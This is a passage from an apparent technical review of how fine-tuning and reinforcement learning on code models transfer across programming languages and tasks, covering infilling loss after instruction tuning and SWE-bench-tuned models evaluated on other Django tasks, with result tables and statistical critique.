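To test transfer, Wu and colleagues ran RL in C++ or Python. None of the three SFT mixes contained Go, PHP or Ruby, so Llama had seen these languages only in pretraining. With C++ as the source language, the non-parallel mix led to better transfer to them than the source-only mix, and the parallel mix was best throughout RL. The parallel mix's lead may partly reflect a better starting point rather than better transfer of what the model learned in RL.

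The baseline was a model with both SFT and RL in the target language. With Python as the source language, the Parallel-SFT model beat this baseline on average across the seven other languages in its SFT mix. The researchers suggest that models may learn more effectively in languages with plenty of pretraining data. The result is striking for RL, but those seven languages were not unseen, because the model had already trained on thousands of programs in each.

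The size of the gains is hard to judge because most of the results are plotted as curves without printed scores. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, since Wu and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem and treated them as independent, although answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

Parallel-SFT acknowledges that transfer in code generation has little practical use. The same problems and tests work for any language, so a developer who wants a model to write better Go can train it in Go. This objection doesn't apply to the paper's other task, code validation, in which the model reads a problem and a program that someone submitted to Codeforces, then decides whether the program is correct. Training data for this task depend on the language, and submissions in Ruby or PHP are scarce.

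For this task, the researchers trained on 6,400 submissions in C++ or Python and tested on sets that included 1,502 programs in Go, 1,150 in Ruby and 992 in PHP. Half the programs in each set were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The results followed broadly the same pattern as those for writing code. There was too little data in the target languages to train a model for comparison, so how much of the gap transfer closed is unknown.

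### Evidence from internal representations

Wu and colleagues expected parallel programs to make the model represent code by what it does rather than by its syntax. To test this, they translated 312 programs for problems that were not in the SFT data into Go, PHP and Ruby. They fed each program to the fine-tuned models and averaged the activations into one vector per layer.

Their main measure is retrieval accuracy, which is how often a program's vector is closer to that of its own translation than to those of the other 311 programs. A random choice would be right about 0.3% of the time. They also calculated how much more similar translations were than unrelated programs, since a model that gives all code similar vectors would otherwise appear to align languages well. On both measures, the parallel mix did best and the source-only mix worst. The differences were largest in the middle layers,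 where earlier research on natural languages also found the most language-independent processing.

This agrees with the proposed explanation but does not establish it. The data mix that improved alignment also improved transfer, but it could have caused each separately. The researchers did not change the representations directly to see whether transfer changed too. The same translation procedure also produced both the training and test programs. Translations of one program probably share variable names and comments, so a model could match some of them by this shared text rather than by what the programs do.

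### CodeM's grid of languages and tasks

Two years earlier, Zan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CODEM*, found much broader transfer with supervised fine-tuning alone. They used six languages and three tasks (writing, explaining and repairing code), which make 18 combinations. They tuned StarCoder 7B on eight of these, covering all three tasks in one language and one task in all six languages, such as all three tasks in Python plus code writing in every language. The other ten combinations pair a language and a task that each appeared in the tuning data, but not together. GPT-3.5 generated the data, and nobody checked that its answers were correct.

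The test was HumanEvalPack, from OctoPack. The table averages pass@1 over the five languages other than Python, so for the row-and-column model it shows only the ten unseen combinations:

| Tuning data | Examples | Explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 21.4 | 17.6 |
| School mathematics | 9,600 | 21.8 | 36.1 |
| Writing Python | 9,600 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| Python row and code-writing column | 4,300 | 27.3 | 43.7 |
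| All 18 cells | 9,600 | 29.1 | 44.5 |

The last two rows use the same number of examples per cell, so the last one is a fair comparison. Training on eight cells closed 76% of the gap on explanation and 97% on repair. A developer could apparently skip more than half the grid and lose little performance.

The mathematics row shows that tuning on school mathematics, which contains no code to repair, closed 69% of the same gap. The repair figure is therefore weak evidence of transfer between programming languages. As with the dialogues in OctoPack, the model probably learned to respond properly to a request and could then use a repair ability it already had. The explanation results are better evidence of transfer, since mathematics data hardly helped with that task.

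Zan and colleagues also removed the only Java cell from this model's training set, which made Java an unseen language. The model still solved 46.9% of the Java repair problems, against 19.5% for the base model. It was less than two points better than the base model at writing and explaining Java, which is well within the noise on 164 problems.

A further experiment tuned the same model on code writing in one language at a time and tested it on eleven. The table shows five of them, with each language's share of a large public code corpus that resembles StarCoder's pretraining data:

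| Test language | Share of corpus | Base model | Tuned on the same language | Tuned on one of eleven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 7.9% | 29.1 | 40.3 | 34.7 to 42.2 |
| JavaScript | 8.4% | 24.8 | 36.0 | 32.9 to 41.6 |
| Rust | 1.2% | 21.1 | 31.4 | 26.2 to 30.1 |
| Bash | 0.4% | 6.3 | 26.5 | 7.5 to 10.1 |
| Racket | under 0.1% | 11.8 | 21.7 | 12.4 to 16.7 |

For Python, tuning on another language worked about as well as tuning on Python. JavaScript data gave the highest score, although a two-point lead means little with one answer per problem. For Bash, no other language closed more than a fifth of the gap. Fine-tuning in another language seems to help more the better the model already knows the target language.

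This also helps to reconcile the results of CodeM and Parallel-SFT. StarCoder had no instruction tuning, so almost any tuning data could improve how it answered requests. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Llama had already learned to answer requests before RL began, so mainly the harder kind of gain remained.

### Results on other models

Wu and colleagues tested one model family at one size, without long reasoning before the answer. They chose Llama because earlier research suggested that Qwen, the stronger alternative, had seen many coding benchmarks in training. Their experiment shows that RL can improve a model in every language separately without the gains transferring between languages, but not that this is true of code models in general. Their model solved only about 12% of the test problems after training, so the results may not hold for much stronger models. They expect Parallel-SFT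 to help larger reasoning models too, but have not tested this.

Experiments on other models confirm the failure for some and not for others. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, also trained models by RL on Codeforces problems, using less common languages. These are pass@1 scores on contest problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Model | RL in | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
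| Qwen3-4B | – | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| | Lua | 23.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| | Julia | 8.4 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| | R | 9.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | – | 7.9 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| | Lua | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| | Julia | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| | R | 8.4 | 5.8 | 9.8 |

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues conclude that training in one language does not lower performance in others. That is roughly true for Python, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both got worse in all six cases where they were trained in one of these three languages and tested in another. Some of the smaller drops may be noise, since repeated Lua runs with the same settings differed by up to three points, but the drops of six and seven points in R are too large to explain that way. DeepSeek-Coder improved in all six cases, though by a point or less in four of them. It had been instruction-tuned but, unlike Qwen3, not trained with RL, so it may have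 had more general skills left to gain.

The same researchers found a possible reason why RL transfers so poorly. They had another model label the errors in Qwen3-4B's OCaml programs before and after RL training in OCaml. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%, while logic errors became slightly more common. If RL mostly teaches a model to avoid mistakes specific to one language, little of what it learns would help in another, whether or not the pretraining data lacks translations.

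In coding agents, supervised fine-tuning on one programming language transfers partly to others. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *Open-SWE-Traces*, tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on trajectories and tested it on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 issues from projects in languages other than Python. The untuned model solved 33.5%, the model tuned on Python trajectories 43.1%, and the model tuned on nine languages 57.1%. Python data alone therefore gave about 41% of the improvement that all nine languages gave, although the untuned score may come from a different harness. When the tuned models reasoned before acting, the Python-only model solved 33.2%, no better than the untuned model, and the nine-language model solved 47.6%.

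Python made up only 23% of the trajectories, so the nine-language model was also trained on far more data. But the additional data raised the score on Python issues by only 1.2 points without reasoning, compared with 14 points on the other languages, so most of the 14-point gain probably came from training on those languages. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) credits a large first stage of fine-tuning for its agent's success on the same benchmark after training mainly on Python. Without that stage, the agent solved 30.8% of the benchmark.

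An agent's tools can also affect transfer. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to find the files that a bug fix should change, then tested them on seven programming languages that were not in the tuning data. Models transferred substantially better with a semantic search tool, which accepts a description in words, than with grep, which searches for exact text. To use grep well, a model has to guess the names that programmers in an unfamiliar language would choose, whereas semantic search matches the description to the code itself.

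## Base and instruct models compared on filling in missing code

Fine-tuning can also weaken skills that a model already has. Infilling, or writing the code that belongs in a gap, is a good test of this because code models learn it in pretraining, whereas instruction datasets consist mainly of requests with complete answers. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with the instruct versions their developers had tuned from them. Infilling scores fell in 18 of 21 comparisons, while scores for writing a function from its description rose in all 14.

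Chang and colleagues call the loss in performance at filling in missing code after instruction tuning an "instruction-tuning tax". Much of this loss seems to come from unsuitable prompts and the instruct models' tendency to generate too much text, so they may have kept most of their ability to do the task.

### How models learn to infill

A language model writes from left to right, so it normally cannot use the code that follows a gap. Infilling training solves this by changing the order of the text. Take this function:

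```
def double(x):
    result = x * 2
    return result
```

To make a training example, developers cut out a piece such as `x * 2` and move it to the end. Special markers, shown here as words in capitals, indicate where each part begins:

```
PREFIX def double(x):
    result = SUFFIX
    return result MIDDLE x * 2
```

The model still learns by predicting the next token, but by the time it reaches `x * 2` it has the code on both sides in its context. When a programmer pauses in the middle of a file, the editor sends the model everything up to the middle marker and inserts whatever the model generates. The model also has to stop in the right place, because adding a sentence of explanation after `x * 2` would break the function.

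Instruct models use a different format, a chat template with its own markers for the user's request and the model's answer. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Completion to Editing* that this template conflicts with the infilling markers. A tester can either send the infilling markers without the template or use the template and ask for the missing code in plain words. Chang and colleagues sent the infilling markers to both the base and instruct versions of each model, so the prompts were identical.

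### Infilling scores fall and function-writing scores rise

Three of their tests measure infilling. HumanEval infilling removes one line from a HumanEval solution, and SAFIM removes blocks, conditions or library calls from programs in four languages. ClassEval infilling removes single lines from Python classes and accepts only an exact match. The other two tests, BigCodeBench and ClassEval completion, give the model a function's first line and description and ask for the rest. The table shows the base model's score, then the instruct model's:

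| Model | HumanEval infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval infilling | BigCodeBench | ClassEval completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 39.7 → 46.5 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 51.8 → 57.5 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
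| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 59.9 | 54.8 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 62.0 → 24.1 | 47.5 → 26.8 | 72.9 → 70.9 | 27.2 → 28.3 | 30.3 → 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 67.8 → 47.0 | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 38.5 → 41.1 | 47.5 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 68.0 → 70.6 | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 47.0 → 49.4 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

The two ClassEval tests show the clearest contrast because they use the same classes. After instruction tuning, the 14B Qwen model was four points worse at restoring a single line and 28 points better at writing a whole method. The gains are unsurprising because the tasks in instruction datasets are usually similar to writing a function from a description.

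On SAFIM, the loss from instruction tuning grew with model size in both families, and the largest DeepSeek model lost 53 of its 64 points. The same model lost almost nothing on the other two infilling tests, which suggests that tuning did not erase its ability to fill in missing code.

Chang and colleagues also counted the problems that only one version of each model solved. On HumanEval infilling, the 14B Qwen base model alone solved 200 problems and the instruct model alone solved 10, which matches their scores. For the two smaller DeepSeek models on the same test, the counts contradict the scores. The 1.3B instruct model alone solved 103 problems and its base model alone solved 48, yet the instruct model's published score is 38 points lower. This contradiction makes the score drops for those two models unreliable. The scores and counts may come from different ways of cleaning up the output.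 The counts confirm the collapse on SAFIM. On BigCodeBench, they show a clear gain for every Qwen model but for none of the DeepSeek models.

The most striking exception, the 1.5B Qwen model's gain of almost 19 points on HumanEval infilling, is probably not a real improvement. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the test. But *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the base version 77.0% on a similar single-line Python test that counts only exact matches on the first line of output. That is far above the 43.4% in the table, even though matching the reference exactly is normally harder than passing tests. The base model probably scored lower in the table because it wrote the right line and then kept going. The 33B DeepSeek model's small gain on HumanEval infilling could be due to chance.

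### Whether the skill is lost or hidden

Chang and colleagues manually sorted 50 failed outputs per model and test by cause of failure. On HumanEval infilling, redundant code accounted for 10% of failures in the 7B Qwen base model and 48% in its instruct version. For the 6.7B DeepSeek model, the share rose from 42% in the base version to 94% in the instruct version.

These are shares of failures, so they do not show whether the models also wrote more wrong code. Multiplying them by each model's failure rate gives a rough answer. The figures are percentages of all problems, for the base model and then the instruct model:

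| Model and test | All failures | Redundant code | Wrong or incomplete code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, HumanEval infilling | 29 → 38 | 3 → 18 | 23 → 20 |
| Qwen 7B, SAFIM | 52 → 54 | 11 → 12 | 41 → 38 |
| Qwen 7B, ClassEval infilling | 20 → 25 | 0 → 1 | 20 → 23 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SAFIM | 40 → 76 | 4 → 44 | 36 → 32 |

In the first and last rows, redundant code explains the whole increase in failures, and wrong code did not become more common. This suggests that the instruct models can still fill in missing code but write too much. In ClassEval infilling, most of the extra failures are wrong lines. The models may have lost some skill there, although exact-match scoring also penalizes correct lines written in a new style.

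The estimates are rough. With only 50 failures per model, those in the last row could be off by about ten points, and an output with redundant code may also contain a mistake that trimming would not fix. Chang and colleagues didn't sort the failures of the 33B DeepSeek model, whose SAFIM score fell furthest, but they searched all outputs automatically for new function or class definitions. Across the three infilling tests, the share of outputs with such a definition rose from about 1% in the DeepSeek base models to between 13% and 17% in the instruct versions. That increase is too small to explain the 33B model's 89% failure rate on SAFIM.

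Changing the prompt gives a more direct test, because it leaves the model's weights alone. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of asking instruct models to infill. One was a request in plain words, for which they report the best of three wordings. The other was a search-and-replace format: the model first copies the lines around the gap, including a comment that marks it, and then writes the same lines with the gap filled. These are their SAFIM scores:

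| Model | Base, with markers | Instruct, plain words | Instruct, search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 70.0 | 38.5 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 73.7 |

For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general-purpose model, the better format recovered 14 of the 20 points between the instruct model and its base. For the Qwen model, it recovered about half the gap. Chang and colleagues got 57.4 from the same Qwen instruct model with the infilling markers, so its measured loss on SAFIM ranges from 12 to 32 points depending on the prompt. As with StarCoder's repair ability in OctoPack, a low score in one format is weak evidence of what the model can do in another.

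The smaller Qwen models do even worse when asked in plain words. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, tested the 7B model on single missing lines, with the functions' descriptions removed. The base model solved 76.0% when prompted with markers, while the instruct model solved 20.8% when given a plain request. Adding a sentence that described the missing code raised the base model to 91.0% but the instruct model only to 21.8%, so not knowing what to write was evidently not the instruct model's main problem.

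Post-processing also affects the comparison, because a fixed rule for cleaning up output can favour one version of a model over another. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, found that cutting the 7B instruct model's answers to one line raised its score on single-line problems from 47.1% to 53.3%. After they tuned the model on about a million infilling examples phrased as requests, its score rose to 91.6%, but the same cut then lowered it to 88.7% because some correct answers ran to several lines.

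Averaged over three kinds of gap, the tuned instruct model scored 64.4%, and a base model that Ahmad and colleagues tuned on the same data scored 63.1%. The earlier instruction tuning had done no lasting harm to the instruct model's ability to fill in missing code, but the model could have lost that ability and relearned it from the million examples.

### Checkpoints from Magicoder's tuning

Comparing finished models does not show when during tuning infilling gets worse, so Chang and colleagues repeated the tuning of Magicoder, an open code model from 2023 with public data and scripts. They tuned the 7B Qwen base model on growing shares of the 75,000 OSS-Instruct tasks, then on growing shares of a set of 110,000 instructions that are more complex. Five of the twelve checkpoints appear below. DS-1000 is a set of data science problems, and HumanEval here is the usual function-writing test.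 Chang and colleagues did not run the base model on these two tests because both use the chat template.

| Training data | HumanEval infilling | SAFIM | ClassEval infilling | BigCodeBench | ClassEval completion | HumanEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.0 | 48.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 | 35.9 | – | – |
| 5% of first set | 72.2 | 46.5 | 78.4 | 38.0 | 50.5 | 81.7 | 12.7 |
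| All of first set | 71.4 | 46.9 | 78.2 | 38.2 | 59.3 | 78.0 | 14.6 |
| Plus 20% of second set | 69.5 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 31.9 | 54.8 | 81.7 | 33.2 |
| Plus 40% of second set | 70.5 | 37.4 | 77.7 | 31.4 | 57.1 | 79.3 | 35.6 |
| Plus all of second set | 70.1 | 45.3 | 77.1 | 27.9 | 59.3 | 81.7 | 37.9 |

After training on 5% of the first set, fewer than 4,000 examples, the model already scored 81.7% on HumanEval, and the remaining data brought no lasting improvement. Its ClassEval completion score had risen by 15 points at the same checkpoint. Its DS-1000 score hardly changed until training on the second set, when it more than doubled.

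Infilling declined only slightly, falling about three points on ClassEval and ending one point lower on HumanEval, whereas the official 7B instruct model is nine points below its base. SAFIM scores fluctuated between 37.4 and 50.9 during the second stage. SAFIM has 17,720 problems, so the choice of problems cannot explain such large swings. They probably reflect variation between training runs or in where the model stopped writing. Chang and colleagues trained only one model per checkpoint, so a small downward trend is hard to distinguish from noise.

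The clearest loss was on BigCodeBench, where the reproduction fell by 12 points while the official instruct model gained seven. Magicoder's recipe is therefore a poor approximation of the official model's tuning. Hui and colleagues used tens of millions of instruction examples, then millions of better ones, and finally preference training. The official model's infilling loss could come from the much larger amount of data, its content or the preference training. DeepSeek's tuning data are not public either. The reproduction does show that 185,000 ordinary coding instructions need not damage infilling much.

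### Instruct models that keep infilling

Developers can protect infilling ability by including infilling examples in the tuning data. Hui and colleagues mixed a small share of these examples into Qwen2.5-Coder's instruction data, so infilling was not strictly an unseen task for those models. This may help explain why they lost less on SAFIM than DeepSeek-Coder did, but they still lost some performance, so a small share was not enough to prevent the problem.

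Zhang and colleagues used a larger share of infilling examples and a format that suits chat. They tuned the 32B Qwen base model on 60,000 general coding instructions and 20,000 infilling examples in the search-and-replace format. The tuned model scored 69.9 on SAFIM, about the same as the base model's 70.0, and did slightly or clearly better than the base model on four other infilling benchmarks. When they instead trained on the same infilling examples written as plain requests, the model was worse at both infilling and general coding. The preserved skill depends heavily on the format, though, as the search-and-replace model scored only 9.8 on SAFIM when asked in plain words. The method also helped the smallest models less.

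Sun and colleagues kept the original markers and added a fourth for an instruction describing the missing code. After tuning on about 123,000 such examples, the 7B Qwen model solved 76.3% of problems without an instruction, about the same as its base version, and 95.8% with one. When they placed the instruction before the prefix, the score without an instruction fell to 60.3%. All their tuning examples were infilling tasks, so the method improves an autocomplete model, but the results don't show that a general assistant would keep the skill.

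Qwen3-Coder-480B, a 2025 instruct model that its developers trained on the search-and-replace format, scored 73.8 on SAFIM with that format and 69.6 with plain-language prompts, compared with 54.4 and 38.5 for the older 32B instruct model. But Qwen3-Coder-480B is also far larger, and Zhang and colleagues give no score for its base version, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new training data.

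According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team has since moved some infilling training earlier, to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. Some examples place the infilling markers inside the chat template, and others use search-and-replace. With equal amounts of data, search-and-replace worked better, which the team attributes to its similarity to the code changes in pretraining data.

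## Models tuned for SWE-bench, tested on other Django tasks

Developers of open coding agents commonly tune a model on GitHub issues, then report its score on SWE-bench Verified, which also consists of GitHub issues. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested seven such models on other kinds of coding task. The models had gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but on the other tasks they did worse than their base models in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in 10.

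This is the most direct evidence so far against transfer in code models. It shows fairly clearly that tuning did not improve the seven models' programming in general. The evidence that tuning made them worse is weaker, because most of the losses came from two models that sometimes did not follow the requested answer format.

### Three tasks from one repository

Shibaev and colleagues took their tasks from Django 4.0.4, from April 2022, because Django supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. If tuning for the benchmark teaches a model to work in real repositories, the benefit should show up on other Django tasks. These tasks are close to the benchmark, but not necessarily to the training data. Together AI reports in *DeepSWE* (2025) that the developers of one of the seven models removed training problems from repositories that SWE-bench Verified also uses.

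The three tasks ask for different things:

| Task | What the model receives | What it must return |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A file with one method's body removed, the method's first line and a description | The whole method |
| Completion | A file that breaks off about halfway through a method, with no description | Only the missing lines |
| Repair | A file with one faulty method, and the output of the failing tests | The whole corrected method |

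About 78% of the test methods had no documentation, so the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write descriptions in a fixed form. Most of the bugs are failed attempts by three Qwen3 models to write the method. For the 61 methods that all three models got right, the researchers created bugs by shuffling some of the code.

They graded answers with Django's own tests. To choose the tests for each method, they first replaced its body with `return None` and recorded which tests failed, dropping any method for which none did. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all the tests recorded for that method. This avoids the overlap scores that CrossCodeBench relies on.

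The researchers also wanted to tune models on Django themselves, so they split its methods into 3,180 for training and 359 for testing. Classes related by inheritance often contain similar code, so they kept each class on the same side of the split as its ancestors and descendants. The test methods have a median length of four lines, and strong models can solve most of them. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, got 88% on writing, 77% on completion and 78% on repair.

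As a more distant test, the researchers added 341 LiveCodeBench problems published after October 1, 2024. Each model answered every question once, from a single prompt and without an agent harness.

### What happened to the seven models

Base model rows show scores, and the other rows show changes from those scores. Bold marks changes too large to attribute to chance, and italics mark borderline changes, based on the calculation after the table.

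| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | **−11.4** | **−33.4** | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | *+4.7* | −2.5 | *−5.6* | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | *−5.0* | *−7.2* | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | *−6.7* | +1.5 |
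| Base: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.8 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | **−9.8** | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | **−47.1** | **−48.8** | **−16.2** | **−8.5** |
| Base: Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | *+4.5* | −0.9 |

The 10 rises and 18 falls were spread unevenly across tasks. Scores for writing a method rose in six of seven models, while scores for completion and repair rose only in DeepSWE-Preview. The repair result is the most surprising, because repair is the task most like resolving a GitHub issue, and closely related tasks usually gained the most in the earlier experiments.

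A likely reason is that the agents learned a different way of repairing code from the one tested here. An agent searches the repository, makes a small edit and can run tests before it submits. Here, the model had to find the faulty method and rewrite it in a single reply.

### Which changes exceed chance

With 359 test methods, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.6 points. In an unpaired comparison, two models' scores would have to differ by about 7.3 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. A paired comparison has a lower threshold, but calculating it requires knowing which test methods each model got right.

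The paper gives enough detail to do this for one comparison. On writing, the 32B base model solved 230 methods and SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 239, including 213 that both solved. The tuned model alone therefore solved 26 and the base model alone 17. With b and c for these two numbers and n for the number of methods, the standard error of the difference is

```
SE = sqrt(b + c - (b - c)²/n) / n = sqrt(26 + 17 - 81/359) / 359 = 1.8 points
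```

A difference would then need to be about 3.6 points to be clear, and the actual gain was 2.5. (The paper also reports that the tuned model fixed 11 earlier failures, which doesn't fit these totals and may refer to only one type of error.) Models whose answers changed more would need a larger difference, so 3.6 points is only a rough minimum for the other comparisons.

Seven of the 28 changes exceed 7.3 points, and all seven are falls. Four belong to SWE-agent-LM-7B, two to OpenHands LM 32B and one to R2EGym-7B-Agent. Another six changes are between 3.6 and 7.3 points, and four of them are falls. The remaining 15 are eight small rises and seven small falls, about what we would expect if tuning had no effect. In total there are 18 falls and 10 rises, which is not decisive because 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

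These margins are somewhat too narrow, because the 359 methods come from only 58 files and 184 families of related classes and so are not independent. The six gains in writing are also less impressive than they look, because four of the models share one base score, which may have been low by chance.

The absence of large gains is more informative. The four 32B Qwen2.5 checkpoints had gained 27 to 33 points on SWE-bench. If even a third of that improvement had carried over to another task, it would have been distinguishable from noise, but none of the 16 comparisons showed such a gain.

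One objection is that Shibaev and colleagues tested each model only once. They concede that readers should give little weight to small differences, and they base their conclusions on the overall pattern. The margins above already account for having a single answer per question, so repeated runs would mainly have helped settle the borderline cases.

### Tuning on one Django task at a time

The seven models came from different teams with different training data. For a more controlled test, Shibaev and colleagues tuned the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 32B on each Django task separately, which gave six new models. The table again shows changes from the base scores, with the same markings:

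| Base model | Tuned on | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Writing | *+7.0* | *−5.6* | *−4.5* | *−5.3* |
| 32B | Completion | +2.0 | **+14.5** | **−22.8** | −2.9 |
| 32B | Repair | *+5.0* | −3.4 | **+8.9** | −2.6 |
| 7B | Writing | *+5.3* | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B | Completion | **−33.2** | **+13.1** | **−16.4** | −0.3 |
| 7B | Repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | **+23.1** | −0.3 |

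All six models improved on the task they were tuned on. On the other tasks, scores rose in 5 comparisons and fell in 13. Only 3 of these 18 changes are clearly larger than chance would explain, and all 3 are drops in scores for the models tuned on completion.

The 7B model tuned on completion shows what went wrong. Its score for writing a method fell from 52.9 to 19.8, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the output format. The prompts for all three tasks ask for one block of Python code, but the contents of that block differ. Suppose a file breaks off in the middle of this method:

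```
def total(self):
    result = 0
```

The right answer to a completion question contains only the missing lines:

```
    for item in self.items:
        result += item.price
    return result
```

A model trained on thousands of such examples may keep returning fragments even when the prompt asks for a whole method. The code in the fragment may be correct, but the file no longer runs without the method's `def` line.

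The other scores fit this explanation. Repair also requires a whole method, and the same model lost 16 points there. On LiveCodeBench, where the prompts look different, it scored 15.0 against 15.2 before tuning, so it could still write programs. The 32B model tuned on completion gained two points on writing but lost 23 on repair, so a larger model can have the same problem. Repair answers have the same form as writing answers, and the models tuned on repair did slightly better on writing at both sizes.

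A second objection concerns the training recipe. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, for three passes over the data with standard settings. They say they wanted a reasonable recipe that practitioners might use, and did not search for the best one. This fairly answers the charge that the gains on the trained tasks could have been larger, but another recipe might still have transferred better, as preference training did in MetaLint.

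The lack of variety in training is a bigger limitation. Each model was trained on one task with one prompt template, and the experiments on FLAN, Super-NaturalInstructions and string rewriting all suggest that such narrow training should transfer poorly. The researchers did not tune a model on two of the Django tasks and test it on the third. Their second experiment therefore gives good evidence about specializing a model, but little about instruction fine-tuning on many tasks.

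### Format errors and real mistakes

If the losses came only from badly formatted answers, better prompts or post-processing might recover them. Shibaev and colleagues therefore compared each tuned checkpoint's answers with those of its base model. Across the seven public models and three Django tasks, the share of correct answers fell from 52.4% before tuning to 43.1% after. They attribute 47.2% of the newly failed answers to formatting, where the grading script could not run the answer or found faulty indentation. They count the other 52.8%, which had problems such as wrong results or invalid syntax, as real mistakes.

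Some of the "real" mistakes may also be format errors, because a model that returns only a fragment of a method can cause a syntax error.

SWE-agent-LM-7B is the most extreme case. On the writing task, 113 of its answers went from correct to unrunnable, mostly because the model wrapped its code in the tags it had learned to use as an agent. The 32B version, tuned on data from the same source, kept to the requested format.

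Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, account for about 87% of the total fall on the Django tasks, and the researchers say both sometimes failed to follow instructions. The average score of the other five fell by less than two points, so for them the data support "no general improvement" much better than "general decline".

### Agents tested without their harness

A more serious objection is that the tests took the agents out of the setting they had trained for. A developer would normally run SWE-agent-LM inside SWE-agent, a harness with tools for searching and editing files. The researchers tried this for the writing task, giving each model ten steps to find the file and write the method:

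| Model | In SWE-agent, 10 steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 8.6 | 64.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6 | 66.6 |

Inside the harness, the tuned models beat their base models by 25 and 31 points. With 75 steps instead of ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, no better than either 32B model scored from a single prompt. Shibaev and colleagues take this as support for their view that some tasks are better solved without a harness and that tuning did not make the model better at writing methods.

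But the same table shows strong transfer by another standard. After training on resolving issues, the models did far better at a different task inside a familiar harness. They had probably learned to operate the harness, since the base models could already write most of the methods when given the file. That is still a gain for someone who uses the model as an agent. How much of the gain would remain with more steps is unknown, because the researchers ran only SWE-agent-LM-32B with 75 steps, citing the cost. They also did not test repair inside the harness, where being able to run the tests might matter most.

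However, a harness does not guarantee transfer. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) tested 32B agents on writing tests that reproduce a bug. Tuning on R2E-Gym data lowered the score from 9.4% to 3.3%, while tuning on SWE-smith data, which was used to train SWE-agent-LM, raised it to 13.8%.

### Two models trained by reinforcement learning

DeepSWE-Preview is the only one of the seven models whose scores rose more often than they fell. Unusually, Together AI and its partners trained it using only reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 issues. Its gains on the Django tasks are too small to prove transfer, but most of the other models got worse.

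Another model trained in this way did better. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained the instruct model Llama-3.3-70B with RL on GitHub issues alone, rewarding it for code changes that resembled the developers' own. For comparison, they tuned the same model with SFT on a mix of issue data, other coding data and general dialogue. The table shows both models' scores on coding tests that their issue data didn't cover. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests per problem. In CRUXEval, a model must work out a function's input or output without running the function.

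| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
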